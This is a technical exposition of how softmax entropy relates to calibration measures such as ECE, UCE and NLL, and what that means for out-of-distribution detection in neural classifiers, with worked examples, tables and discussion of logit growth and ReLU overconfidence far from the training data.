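# Calibration of softmax entropy and its effect on out-of-distribution detection

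## Softmax scores, calibration and the detection task

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a classifier's training data. A neural network that sorts photographs into ten categories returns one of those ten for any picture, including an X-ray or a page of text, so a system built around it needs another signal to identify inputs that fit none of them. The signal that requires the least extra computation comes from the probabilities the network already assigns to the categories. When the probability is spread over several categories instead of concentrated on one, the input may be OOD. Softmax entropy measures that spread. Calibration is a different property of the same probabilities, and describes how well they match the frequency with which the classifier is right.

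### From an image to a decision

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, and a photograph of a cat. The network turns the pixels into three raw class scores, called logits; say they are 4, 2 and 1. Logits have no fixed scale and may be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

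where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, their sum is 64.71, and the probabilities come out at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The entropy of these probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The three terms are 0.143, 0.248 and 0.133, which add up to 0.524 nats. Dog, at 11%, contributes more than cat, at 84%, because entropy is quite sensitive to the probability outside the top class. The minimum entropy is zero, when one class has all the probability, and the maximum is log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Here the maximum is log 3, or 1.099.

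If the same network is given a photograph of a tractor, the logits might be 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the entropy is 1.020 nats. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the first picture and passes on the label "cat", but flags the tractor. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs some forty detection methods under common conditions, describes a detector in general as a score computed on top of a classifier and a threshold at or above which the input counts as OOD. Methods that compute their score from an already trained network without changing its weights are called post-hoc.

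The tractor's logits were chosen to suit the example. Softmax entropy depends only on the logits, so if the tractor's had been 4, 2 and 1, its entropy would have been 0.524 nats and it would have been accepted as a cat.

A still simpler score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the class probabilities, which is 0.844 for the cat and 0.506 for the tractor. A low MSP marks an input as suspect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. With two classes, MSP and entropy rank all inputs identically, but with three their rankings can differ. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) share an MSP of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040. The difference seems to have been small in early experiments. Hendrycks and Gimpel report in a footnote that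 they also tried the KL divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, and that its detection results correlated highly with those of MSP. In its usual form this divergence is log K minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, in reverse.

### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. In most of the literature on classifiers, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true class is not among the classes the network was trained to recognize. Under this label-based rule, which Zhang and colleagues follow, a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID if "dog" is one of those classes.

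Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. CIFAR-10, a common training dataset, contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 (photographs from the same source, in a hundred other classes) and Tiny ImageNet in the near group. Their far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

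The border between near and far OOD data is partly conventional. ImageNet's thousand varied classes are too many to separate near from far cleanly by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how well detectors performed on them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead measures distances between datasets in the feature space of CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, and sorts the datasets into near, mid and far groups. The house-number dataset is "mid" for CIFAR classifiers and "far" for a Tiny ImageNet classifier.

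### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two dominant metrics. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half (*In or Out?*, 2023). Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC requires no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring or doubling every entropy leaves it unchanged.

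FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. It measures performance at that one operating point, and lower is better. For entropy, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the ID entropies. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) applies the same rule to negative entropy, with the threshold at the 5th percentile of the ID values.

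A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still have a very high FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) applied the MSP score to a Wide ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and images of Gaussian noise as the OOD data. The AUROC was 0.843, but the FPR95 was 99.2%. Most CIFAR-100 images received higher confidence than the noise, but the lowest-scoring 5% received lower confidence than nearly all of it. A threshold low enough to accept the other 95% therefore accepted nearly all the noise too.

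Papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class, and the choice changes what FPR95 measures. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags, and the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, some papers that state neither, and published FPR95 figures that are different metrics under one name. AUROC is unaffected, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores gives the same number. From here on, ID is the positive class, and FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

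The way the threshold is chosen also matters, because a deployed system has one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues built on MSP, and fixed its threshold so that it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. At that threshold, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of the scene dataset LSUN, and 50.9% of the house numbers. Tuning a separate threshold for each OOD dataset would have hidden much of that spread. They recommend setting the threshold on ID data, or on a validation set of OOD inputs not used in the final test.

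### Calibration

Calibration in the usual sense concerns ID inputs alone. Among predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 in 100 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $Y$ is the true class, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ the probability attached to it. For a softmax classifier that probability is just the MSP, so the detection baseline and the usual definition of calibration concern the same number.

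A finite test set never holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8, so evaluators group predictions into bins of similar confidence, often fifteen of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size:

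$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first bin contains 600 predictions with average confidence 0.95, of which 540 are correct, an accuracy of 0.90. The second contains 400 with average confidence 0.70, of which 240 are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so an underconfident classifier can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

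The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the log of the probability given to the true class. For the photograph above, it is 0.17 if the animal is a cat and 3.17 if it is a horse. The NLL is also the usual training loss, under the name cross-entropy. Its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true class frequencies given the input. This is a stricter requirement than a low ECE, which a classifier can achieve with rather uninformative predictions.

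The simplest way to adjust softmax confidence is to divide every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 2 the cat's logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, and the entropy rises from 0.524 to 0.906 nats. "Cat" remains the top class at any temperature, so accuracy does not change. As T grows, the probabilities approach 1/K each, and as T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. At T = 2 the entropy exceeds the old threshold of 0.9, so the detector would now flag the cat. Any change of temperature therefore requires a new threshold, which is easy to forget when comparing a detector before and after calibration.

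### Two lines of work and one question

Research on OOD detection and calibration in neural networks took its current shape within about a year. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper gave the field of OOD detection its name and its standard evaluation. They tested MSP on images, text and speech, both for detecting OOD inputs and for detecting the classifier's own mistakes on ID inputs, now often called failure prediction. The AUROC for OOD detection was 0.95 with CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD. It was only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, where the ID and OOD data were much more similar.

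Their clearest example was a classifier of handwritten digits. It gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as the probability that the noise is a particular digit. Yet the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 0.90, because real digits mostly got even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but still useful for detection.

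Guo and colleagues compared a small network of 1990s design with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate but much worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for the older network. Most of the networks in their study had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. Fitting a single temperature on held-out data reduced the ResNet's ECE to 0.013.

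Both papers describe networks that were current when they were written. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer ImageNet models tend to be underconfident, with confidence below their accuracy. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older and less accurate Vision Transformer. There are also now dozens of alternatives to MSP for detection. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.852 on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet, while ASH, a method that prunes the network's internal activations, reached 0.957. On CIFAR-10, MSP did better, with 0.907 against 0.785 for ASH, and no method was best in every case. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple softmax scores were best at failure prediction, while other families of scores were often better at detecting OOD inputs.

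When a detector takes its score from a classifier, practitioners often assume that the classifier's calibration substantially affects what the detector can do. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes many approaches as calibrating the classifier first and then computing the OOD score, because poorly calibrated confidences are common, especially away from the training data. The assumption is plausible because entropy is a function of the probabilities, so wrong probabilities give wrong entropies.

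However, the definitions of ECE and AUROC have little in common. ECE compares average confidence with accuracy on ID inputs, while AUROC depends on how ID and OOD inputs are ranked relative to each other. Suppose a classifier gives every input, ID or OOD, the same probabilities up to a permutation of the classes, with 0.8 as the highest. If it is right on 80% of ID inputs, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration, OOD detection and failure prediction as three separate problems, and reports that many popular calibration methods make failure prediction worse.

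Margaryan and Hamelryck's measurements show how loose the link can be. They trained six small Bayesian networks, which average their predictions over many sampled sets of weights, on handwritten digits, and used entropy to detect pictures of clothing:

| Hidden layer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral BCCB | 0.016 | 0.811 |
| Spectral circulant | 0.022 | 0.829 |
| Dense | 0.024 | 0.840 |
| Convolutional | 0.038 | 0.621 |
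| Circulant | 0.081 | 0.781 |
| BCCB | 0.083 | 0.730 |

Circulant and BCCB layers are compact designs that reuse the same weights in shifted positions. The table cannot isolate the effect of calibration on detection, because the six networks also differ in accuracy and architecture. The three best-calibrated networks are also the three best detectors, which seems to support calibrating first, but the convolutional network has less than half the calibration error of the two below it and detects clothing worse than either. A cleaner test would take one network, change only its calibration, and measure detection again.

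## What it means for softmax entropy to be calibrated

Measuring how a change in a network's calibration alone affects detection requires a definition of calibration that fits the detector's score. ECE uses only the top probability of each prediction, but entropy depends on all K probabilities, so calibrated entropy needs a condition on the whole probability vector.

### Calibration of the whole probability vector

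Suppose a three-class network outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for many ID inputs, an example that Baan, Aziz and colleagues give in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). If the network is calibrated in the full sense, 90% of those inputs belong to the first class, 7% to the second and 3% to the third. The same must hold for every other vector it outputs:

$$P(Y = k \mid p(X) = p) = p_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every output } p$$

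This condition is called distribution calibration. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls it joint calibration and lists two weaker conditions. Classwise calibration takes each class separately, so 7% of all inputs given a probability of 0.07 for "dog" should be dogs, whatever the other probabilities are. Top-label calibration, which ECE estimates, concerns only the predicted class. Researchers mostly settle for the weaker conditions because the full one is hard to check. Checking it directly requires counting outcomes across inputs with the same probability vector, and a network with a thousand classes hardly ever outputs the same vector twice.

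### Entropy as a forecast of the loss

Take all the ID inputs that receive one particular vector $p$, and let $c_k$ be the share of them that belongs to class $k$. Their average NLL is $-\sum_k c_k \log p_k$, and their entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. The two sums differ only in their weights. Under distribution calibration $c$ equals $p$, so the sums are equal, and averaging over all the vectors that the network outputs gives

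$$\mathbb{E}[H(p(X))] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_Y(X)]$$

A calibrated network's mean entropy on ID data therefore equals its mean NLL.

Entropy is the NLL that a network would incur if nature drew the labels from the network's own probabilities. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, treat it as a forecast of the loss and work out the forecast's error for two classes:

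$$\text{loss} - \text{entropy} = (y - p)\,H'(p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 or 0, $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1, and $H'$ is the slope of the entropy curve. Calibration makes $y - p$ average to zero at each value of $p$, so the errors average to zero too. *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (2023) contains a short proof of the same result for any number of classes.

For a miscalibrated network, the two averages can be far apart. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine, but the top class is correct only 90% of the time, and the other nine are equally likely to be correct the rest of the time.

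| Quantity | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Reported entropy | 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 6.80 | 0.078 |
| Entropy of the true frequencies | 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.10 × 4.50 | 0.545 |
| Expected NLL | 0.90 × 0.010 + 0.10 × 6.80 | 0.689 |

Confidence and accuracy differ by only 0.09, but the softmax entropy is a seventh of the true entropy. This is because the network gives the classes other than the top one a tenth of their true total probability, and those classes contribute most of the entropy. The expected NLL is 0.144 nats higher than the true entropy because the predicted probabilities are wrong.

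### Equal averages with wrong probabilities

The converse is false, since mean entropy can equal mean NLL in a badly calibrated network. Gollakota and colleagues give the simplest case, a two-class predictor that always assigns probability one half to each class. Its entropy and NLL are both log 2 on every input, whatever the label, so the averages agree even if 90% of the inputs belong to one class.

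Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose a two-class network gives half its inputs a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 80% of them, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.75 and is right on 95%. The mean NLL is 0.220 nats above the entropy in the overconfident half and 0.220 nats below it in the underconfident half. Overall, mean entropy and mean NLL are both 0.444 nats, although the ECE is 0.15.

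A stricter test compares entropy with average NLL at each level of entropy. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, derive this conditional test from top-label calibration by replacing right-or-wrong with the log loss, then study the simpler version that compares overall averages. The conditional test would catch the network with the two halves, but a network can still pass it with wrong probabilities. Suppose a three-class network outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) when the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Both minor classes have a reported probability of 0.2, so the NLL is the same whichever of them occurs. The average NLL is therefore 0.950 nats, which equals the reported entropy, while the entropy of the true frequencies is 0.673 nats.

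A single equation cannot determine K probabilities. Fitting a temperature by NLL enforces this equation on the fitting data, so a network that then passes the check may still have the wrong entropy for most of its inputs.

### What a low ECE leaves open

A network can have zero ECE and still have the wrong entropy, because ECE depends only on the top probability. Consider a ten-class network that outputs a top probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. If one other class holds the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the other nine classes share it equally, the entropy is 1.55 nats. Suppose each image has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, but the network predicts cat with probability 0.6 and spreads the rest equally over the other nine classes. Its ECE is zero, but it overstates the entropy by 0.88 nats.

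The range of entropies possible at a given top probability narrows as that probability rises. With ten classes, a top probability of 0.9 allows entropies from 0.33 to 0.54, and one of 0.99 allows only 0.056 to 0.078. Top-label calibration therefore nearly fixes the entropy of confident predictions but constrains the entropy of uncertain ones only loosely. A detector's threshold usually falls among the uncertain predictions, because the detector has to accept 95% of ID inputs.

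### Measures aimed at entropy itself

The best-known attempt to measure the calibration of entropy directly is the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*. They divide the entropy by log K, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and ask that this normalized entropy equal the error rate. Among predictions with a normalized entropy of 0.2, one in five should be wrong. As with ECE, the calculation groups predictions into bins:

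$$\text{UCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{err}(B_m) - \text{unc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\text{err}(B_m)$ is the error rate in bin $m$ and $\text{unc}(B_m)$ is the average normalized entropy there.

A perfectly calibrated network generally fails this test. In the ten-class case, a network with a calibrated top probability of 0.90 and the rest spread evenly has a normalized entropy of 0.545 divided by 2.303, or 0.24, but an error rate of 0.10. To bring its UCE to zero, it would have to be overconfident, with a top probability of about 0.965. The mismatch is larger with two classes, where a calibrated confidence of 0.90 gives a normalized entropy of 0.47.

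Laves and colleagues concede that entropy need not match the error rate, but defend the measure because lower uncertainty should mean fewer errors. That argument supports ranking predictions by entropy, but not equating entropy with the error rate. One reviewer made much the same objection in the conference reviews, which they printed with their paper. Replying to another reviewer, they gave the example of a two-class predictor that always outputs one half on balanced data. Its ECE is zero, but its UCE is 0.5. They counted this in favour of UCE, because ECE rewards an uninformative predictor. But that predictor is calibrated in the full sense, so its UCE of 0.5 must reflect something other than miscalibration.

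*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals, adjusts the target for two classes to an error rate of half the normalized entropy, because a maximally uncertain two-class prediction is wrong half the time. This target is exact only at minimum and maximum entropy. For example, predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.90 have an error rate of 0.10, but half their normalized entropy is 0.23.

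The two measures can move in opposite directions on real networks. Laves and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which randomly disables units, and averaged 25 random passes at test time. On images of house numbers, temperature scaling lowered the classwise ECE of a ResNet-34 from 2.37% to 1.47% but raised its classwise UCE from 2.07% to 3.47%. A DenseNet-121 showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling roughly halved both measures for a ResNet-101. Laves and colleagues suggest that temperature scaling can slightly harm a network that is already well calibrated. Given the arithmetic above, it seems at least as likely that UCE was penalizing correct entropies. *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures* (2024) treats the two measures as distinct and proposes separate names for the quality scores built on them.

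Other conversions from entropy to confidence have a similar weakness. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) applies the ECE formula to a confidence of 1/(1+H), where H is the average entropy over a language model's output. The paper describes the result as entropy–accuracy alignment instead of calibration in the standard sense. This distinction is needed because the formula would give the calibrated ten-class vector above a confidence of 0.65, even though its accuracy is 0.90.

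Comparing entropy with NLL avoids this problem, because calibration implies that their averages are equal. Cao and colleagues defined the entropy calibration error as the absolute difference between the two averages and measured it in language models of up to 72 billion parameters. Entropy on generated text exceeded NLL on human text, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. On ordinary prose, the gap shrank very little with model size. Language models accumulate errors because they build on their own earlier output, whereas a classifier makes a single prediction. For a classifier, both averages can be computed from one labelled test set. The signed difference is more informative than the absolute one, because if NLL is higher than entropy, the entropy understates uncertainty on average.

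### Calibration, grouping and aleatoric loss

Because its expected value is lowest at the true probabilities, NLL counts as a proper score. The Brier score, the squared distance between the probability vector and the label, is another. Every strictly proper score splits into three parts, a result that Zhu and colleagues use to explain why calibration and the ability to separate inputs can diverge. For NLL the split is

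$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_Y] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, c)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(q)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

As before, $p$ is the network's output and $c$ gives the class frequencies among all inputs with that output. The vector $q$ gives the true class probabilities for the individual input. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log(a_k/b_k)$, is the extra NLL from predicting $b$ when the true probabilities are $a$, and it is zero only if $a = b$.

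Calibration loss comes from reporting $p$ when the frequencies are $c$. Grouping loss comes from giving the same output to inputs whose true probabilities differ. Aleatoric loss comes from ambiguity in the inputs, such as an image too blurred for anyone to identify, and no classifier can remove it.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) defines a class of measures, the proper calibration errors, using a closely related split into calibration and sharpness. For NLL, the corresponding error is the calibration term above. Unlike ECE or UCE, it is zero exactly when the whole vector is calibrated. It is 0.277 nats for the network that output (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for frequencies of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, where comparing entropy with NLL showed no error. Calculating it requires the frequencies for whole vectors, which brings back the earlier counting problem. Gruber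 offers an estimator for this.

For a calibrated network, $c$ equals $p$ and the calibration term is zero, so the mean entropy equals the grouping loss plus the aleatoric loss. Calibrated entropy therefore includes both uncertainty inherent in the input and uncertainty that a better network could remove. Of the 0.689 nats in the ten-class example, 0.144 are calibration loss, and the remaining 0.545 could be aleatoric loss or grouping loss. They are all aleatoric loss if each image is truly ambiguous, with a 90% chance of the top class. If instead nine images in ten clearly show the top class and the tenth clearly shows something else, the 0.545 nats are all grouping loss, and a network that recognized the tenth image could have zero entropy on every image.

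### Calibrated and useless for ranking

The extreme case of grouping loss is a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it outputs 0.1 for each class. All inputs receive this same vector, and exactly a tenth of them belong to each class, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence and accuracy are both 10%, and its entropy and NLL are both log 10, or 2.303 nats.

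A classifier that gives each CIFAR-10 class a probability of 0.1 on every input is calibrated on CIFAR-10, but its entropy can't separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. A frog, a truck and an X-ray all get the same entropy, so the AUROC is 0.5. If we assume that nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs have one clear class, almost all of the classifier's cross-entropy loss of 2.3 nats is grouping loss. Recalibration can't help, because the classifier is already calibrated and any function applied to a constant output gives another constant.

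Grouping is harder to notice when it is less extreme. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated test that assigns some patients a cancer risk of 0.6. Half of these patients might belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to one in which only 20% do. The predicted entropy is 0.673 nats for every patient, but the true entropy is 0 in the first subgroup and 0.500 in the second, an average of 0.250. The other 0.423 nats come from giving both subgroups the same risk.

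Nobody can observe an input's true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions according to the network's internal features, and compare accuracy between the regions. If predictions with 0.7 confidence are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the network has grouping loss even if their average accuracy is 70%. They applied this to 15 pretrained ImageNet classifiers.

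Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. A recalibrated ConvNeXt had the right accuracy at each confidence level overall, but was strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. Recalibration left the estimated grouping loss unchanged. On the ordinary ImageNet validation set, the researchers found little or no grouping loss, but their method gives only a lower bound, so the true loss could be larger. They interpreted the difference between the datasets as a sign that grouping loss grows out of distribution. Under the label-based rule, however, ImageNet-R is a change of style within known classes, so this result concerns ID inputs that look unfamiliar. Their experiment with BART, a language model that judged whether a topic fitted a question, is closer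 to the OOD case. Grouping loss appeared for topics absent from the model's fine-tuning data but not for the other topics.

A second model can help detect the same kind of failure. Gollakota and colleagues trained regression models to predict a classifier's loss from its input and output, then compared these predictions with the loss forecast implied by the classifier's output alone. They proved that a loss predictor can beat this forecast only if the classifier violates multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. In experiments on bank-customer data, which used squared loss instead of NLL, the regression models gained most where subgroup calibration was worst. The gain was negligible for classifiers based on logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks. The test is also practical for entropy. If a regression model predicts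 the NLL better than entropy does, the inputs contain information about the network's errors that its entropy doesn't capture.

Datasets with many labels per input allow a more direct comparison. Baan and colleagues used sentence pairs that 100 people had each judged as entailment, contradiction or neither, and compared the entropy of a RoBERTa language model with the entropy of the human votes for each pair. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but cut the mean absolute error in entropy only from 0.30 to 0.21. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these pairs, so the errors are probably larger than on ordinary data. ECE also depends on which label is treated as correct. An oracle that reproduced the human vote shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the model before temperature scaling, because ECE was computed against the majority label. The oracle always picked that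 label, so it was always right, but its average confidence was only about 0.75. The same oracle would be perfectly calibrated against the label of one randomly chosen annotator.

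## Why trained networks report too little entropy

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the expected NLL would produce calibrated entropy, because the expected NLL is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Real networks are trained with many passes over a finite dataset, and most can fit it almost perfectly. Their logits then grow too large for their error rate on new inputs. In networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, the logits also grow without limit as an input moves away from the data, even if training went well.

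### Logit growth during training

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, split the logit vector into a length and a direction:

$$z = \|z\| \cdot \hat{z}$$

The norm $\|z\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits, and the direction $\hat{z}$ is a vector of length 1. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the norm is 4.58 and the direction is (0.873, 0.436, 0.218). The direction determines the predicted class. Multiplying all the logits by some s above 1 changes only the norm, so the predicted class stays the same while its probability rises. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/s.

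Suppose the photograph is in the training set with the label "cat", and the network gives the same logits to a group of test images, of which 80% are cats and 20% are dogs.

| Logits | Confidence | Entropy | NLL, training image | Mean NLL, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.524 | 0.170 | 0.570 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.980 | 0.107 | 0.021 | 0.821 |
| 12, 6, 3 | 0.997 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 1.203 |

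Tripling the logits reduces both the training loss and the entropy to nearly zero. Test accuracy is 80% in every row, but the test NLL more than doubles because the loss on each dog rises to over 6 nats.

The point at which this growth stops follows from the derivative of the mean NLL with respect to the scale s:

$$\frac{d\,\overline{\text{NLL}}}{ds} = \frac{\overline{\text{NLL}} - \overline{H}}{s}$$

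Scaling up the logits lowers the mean NLL on the training set as long as the mean entropy there is higher than the NLL. If the network classifies every training image correctly, this is always true, so the NLL keeps falling towards zero as the logits grow, and no finite scale is best. If some training errors remain, the logits stop growing when the two means are equal. In both cases, training fits the entropy to the NLL on the training set. Both are higher on new images, but the NLL usually rises by more, so the network reports too little entropy on them.

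Wei and colleagues found that the norm of the logit vector rose as a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. By the end of training, most confidence scores for both datasets were high. Their remedy, LogitNorm, holds the norm constant during training. But the norm is an imperfect measure of confidence. Adding 100 to every logit greatly increases the norm but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

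Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. Over the remaining epochs, the NLL got worse while the error improved from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest NLL would have given better probabilities but lower accuracy, so people who pick the most accurate checkpoint tend to get an overconfident one.

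Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks and found that ECE grew with both depth and width. Batch normalization, which standardizes the activations inside a network, worsened the calibration of a six-layer network even though it slightly improved accuracy. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim to have shown causes, but most of these results fit the mechanism above, because bigger networks fit the training set more easily and weight decay limits the size of the logits. The effect of batch normalization is harder to explain this way.

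A network can have a low ECE even if its logits have grown large. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a network that is overconfident throughout cannot have an ECE above its error rate. One of Guo and colleagues' networks had an ECE of 0.44% on house numbers, but its error rate was only 1.98%. They point out that the ratio of ECE to error was similar on harder datasets.

### Confidence far from the training data

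A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost any ray leading away from the data.

The proof relies on these networks being piecewise linear. They divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row, $v_k$, for each class. This holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and for average and max pooling.

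Now take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it travels outward along a ray. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

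The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the second stays fixed, so the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds all the others by a growing margin. The probability of that class therefore tends to 1, and the entropy tends to zero.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The words "almost any" ray exclude only the directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without bound. It makes no assumption about training, so it applies even to a network that is perfectly calibrated on its ID data.

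Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature T divides the gap by T, but the gap still grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the limit is the same. For example, if the logits of three classes in the outermost region are $0.5\alpha + 1$, $0.3\alpha + 2$ and $0.1\alpha + 3$, the gap between the first two after scaling is $(0.2\alpha - 1)/T$, and the gap between the first and third is twice that. Both grow without bound as $\alpha$ increases, so the entropy approaches 0 for any fixed T.

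| α | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.832 | 1.095 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.874 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

A temperature of 10 makes the output at α = 10 almost uniform, but it only moves the collapse about ten times farther out. To prevent the collapse, the temperature would have to grow at least in proportion to the distance, but a temperature fitted once on ID data is constant.

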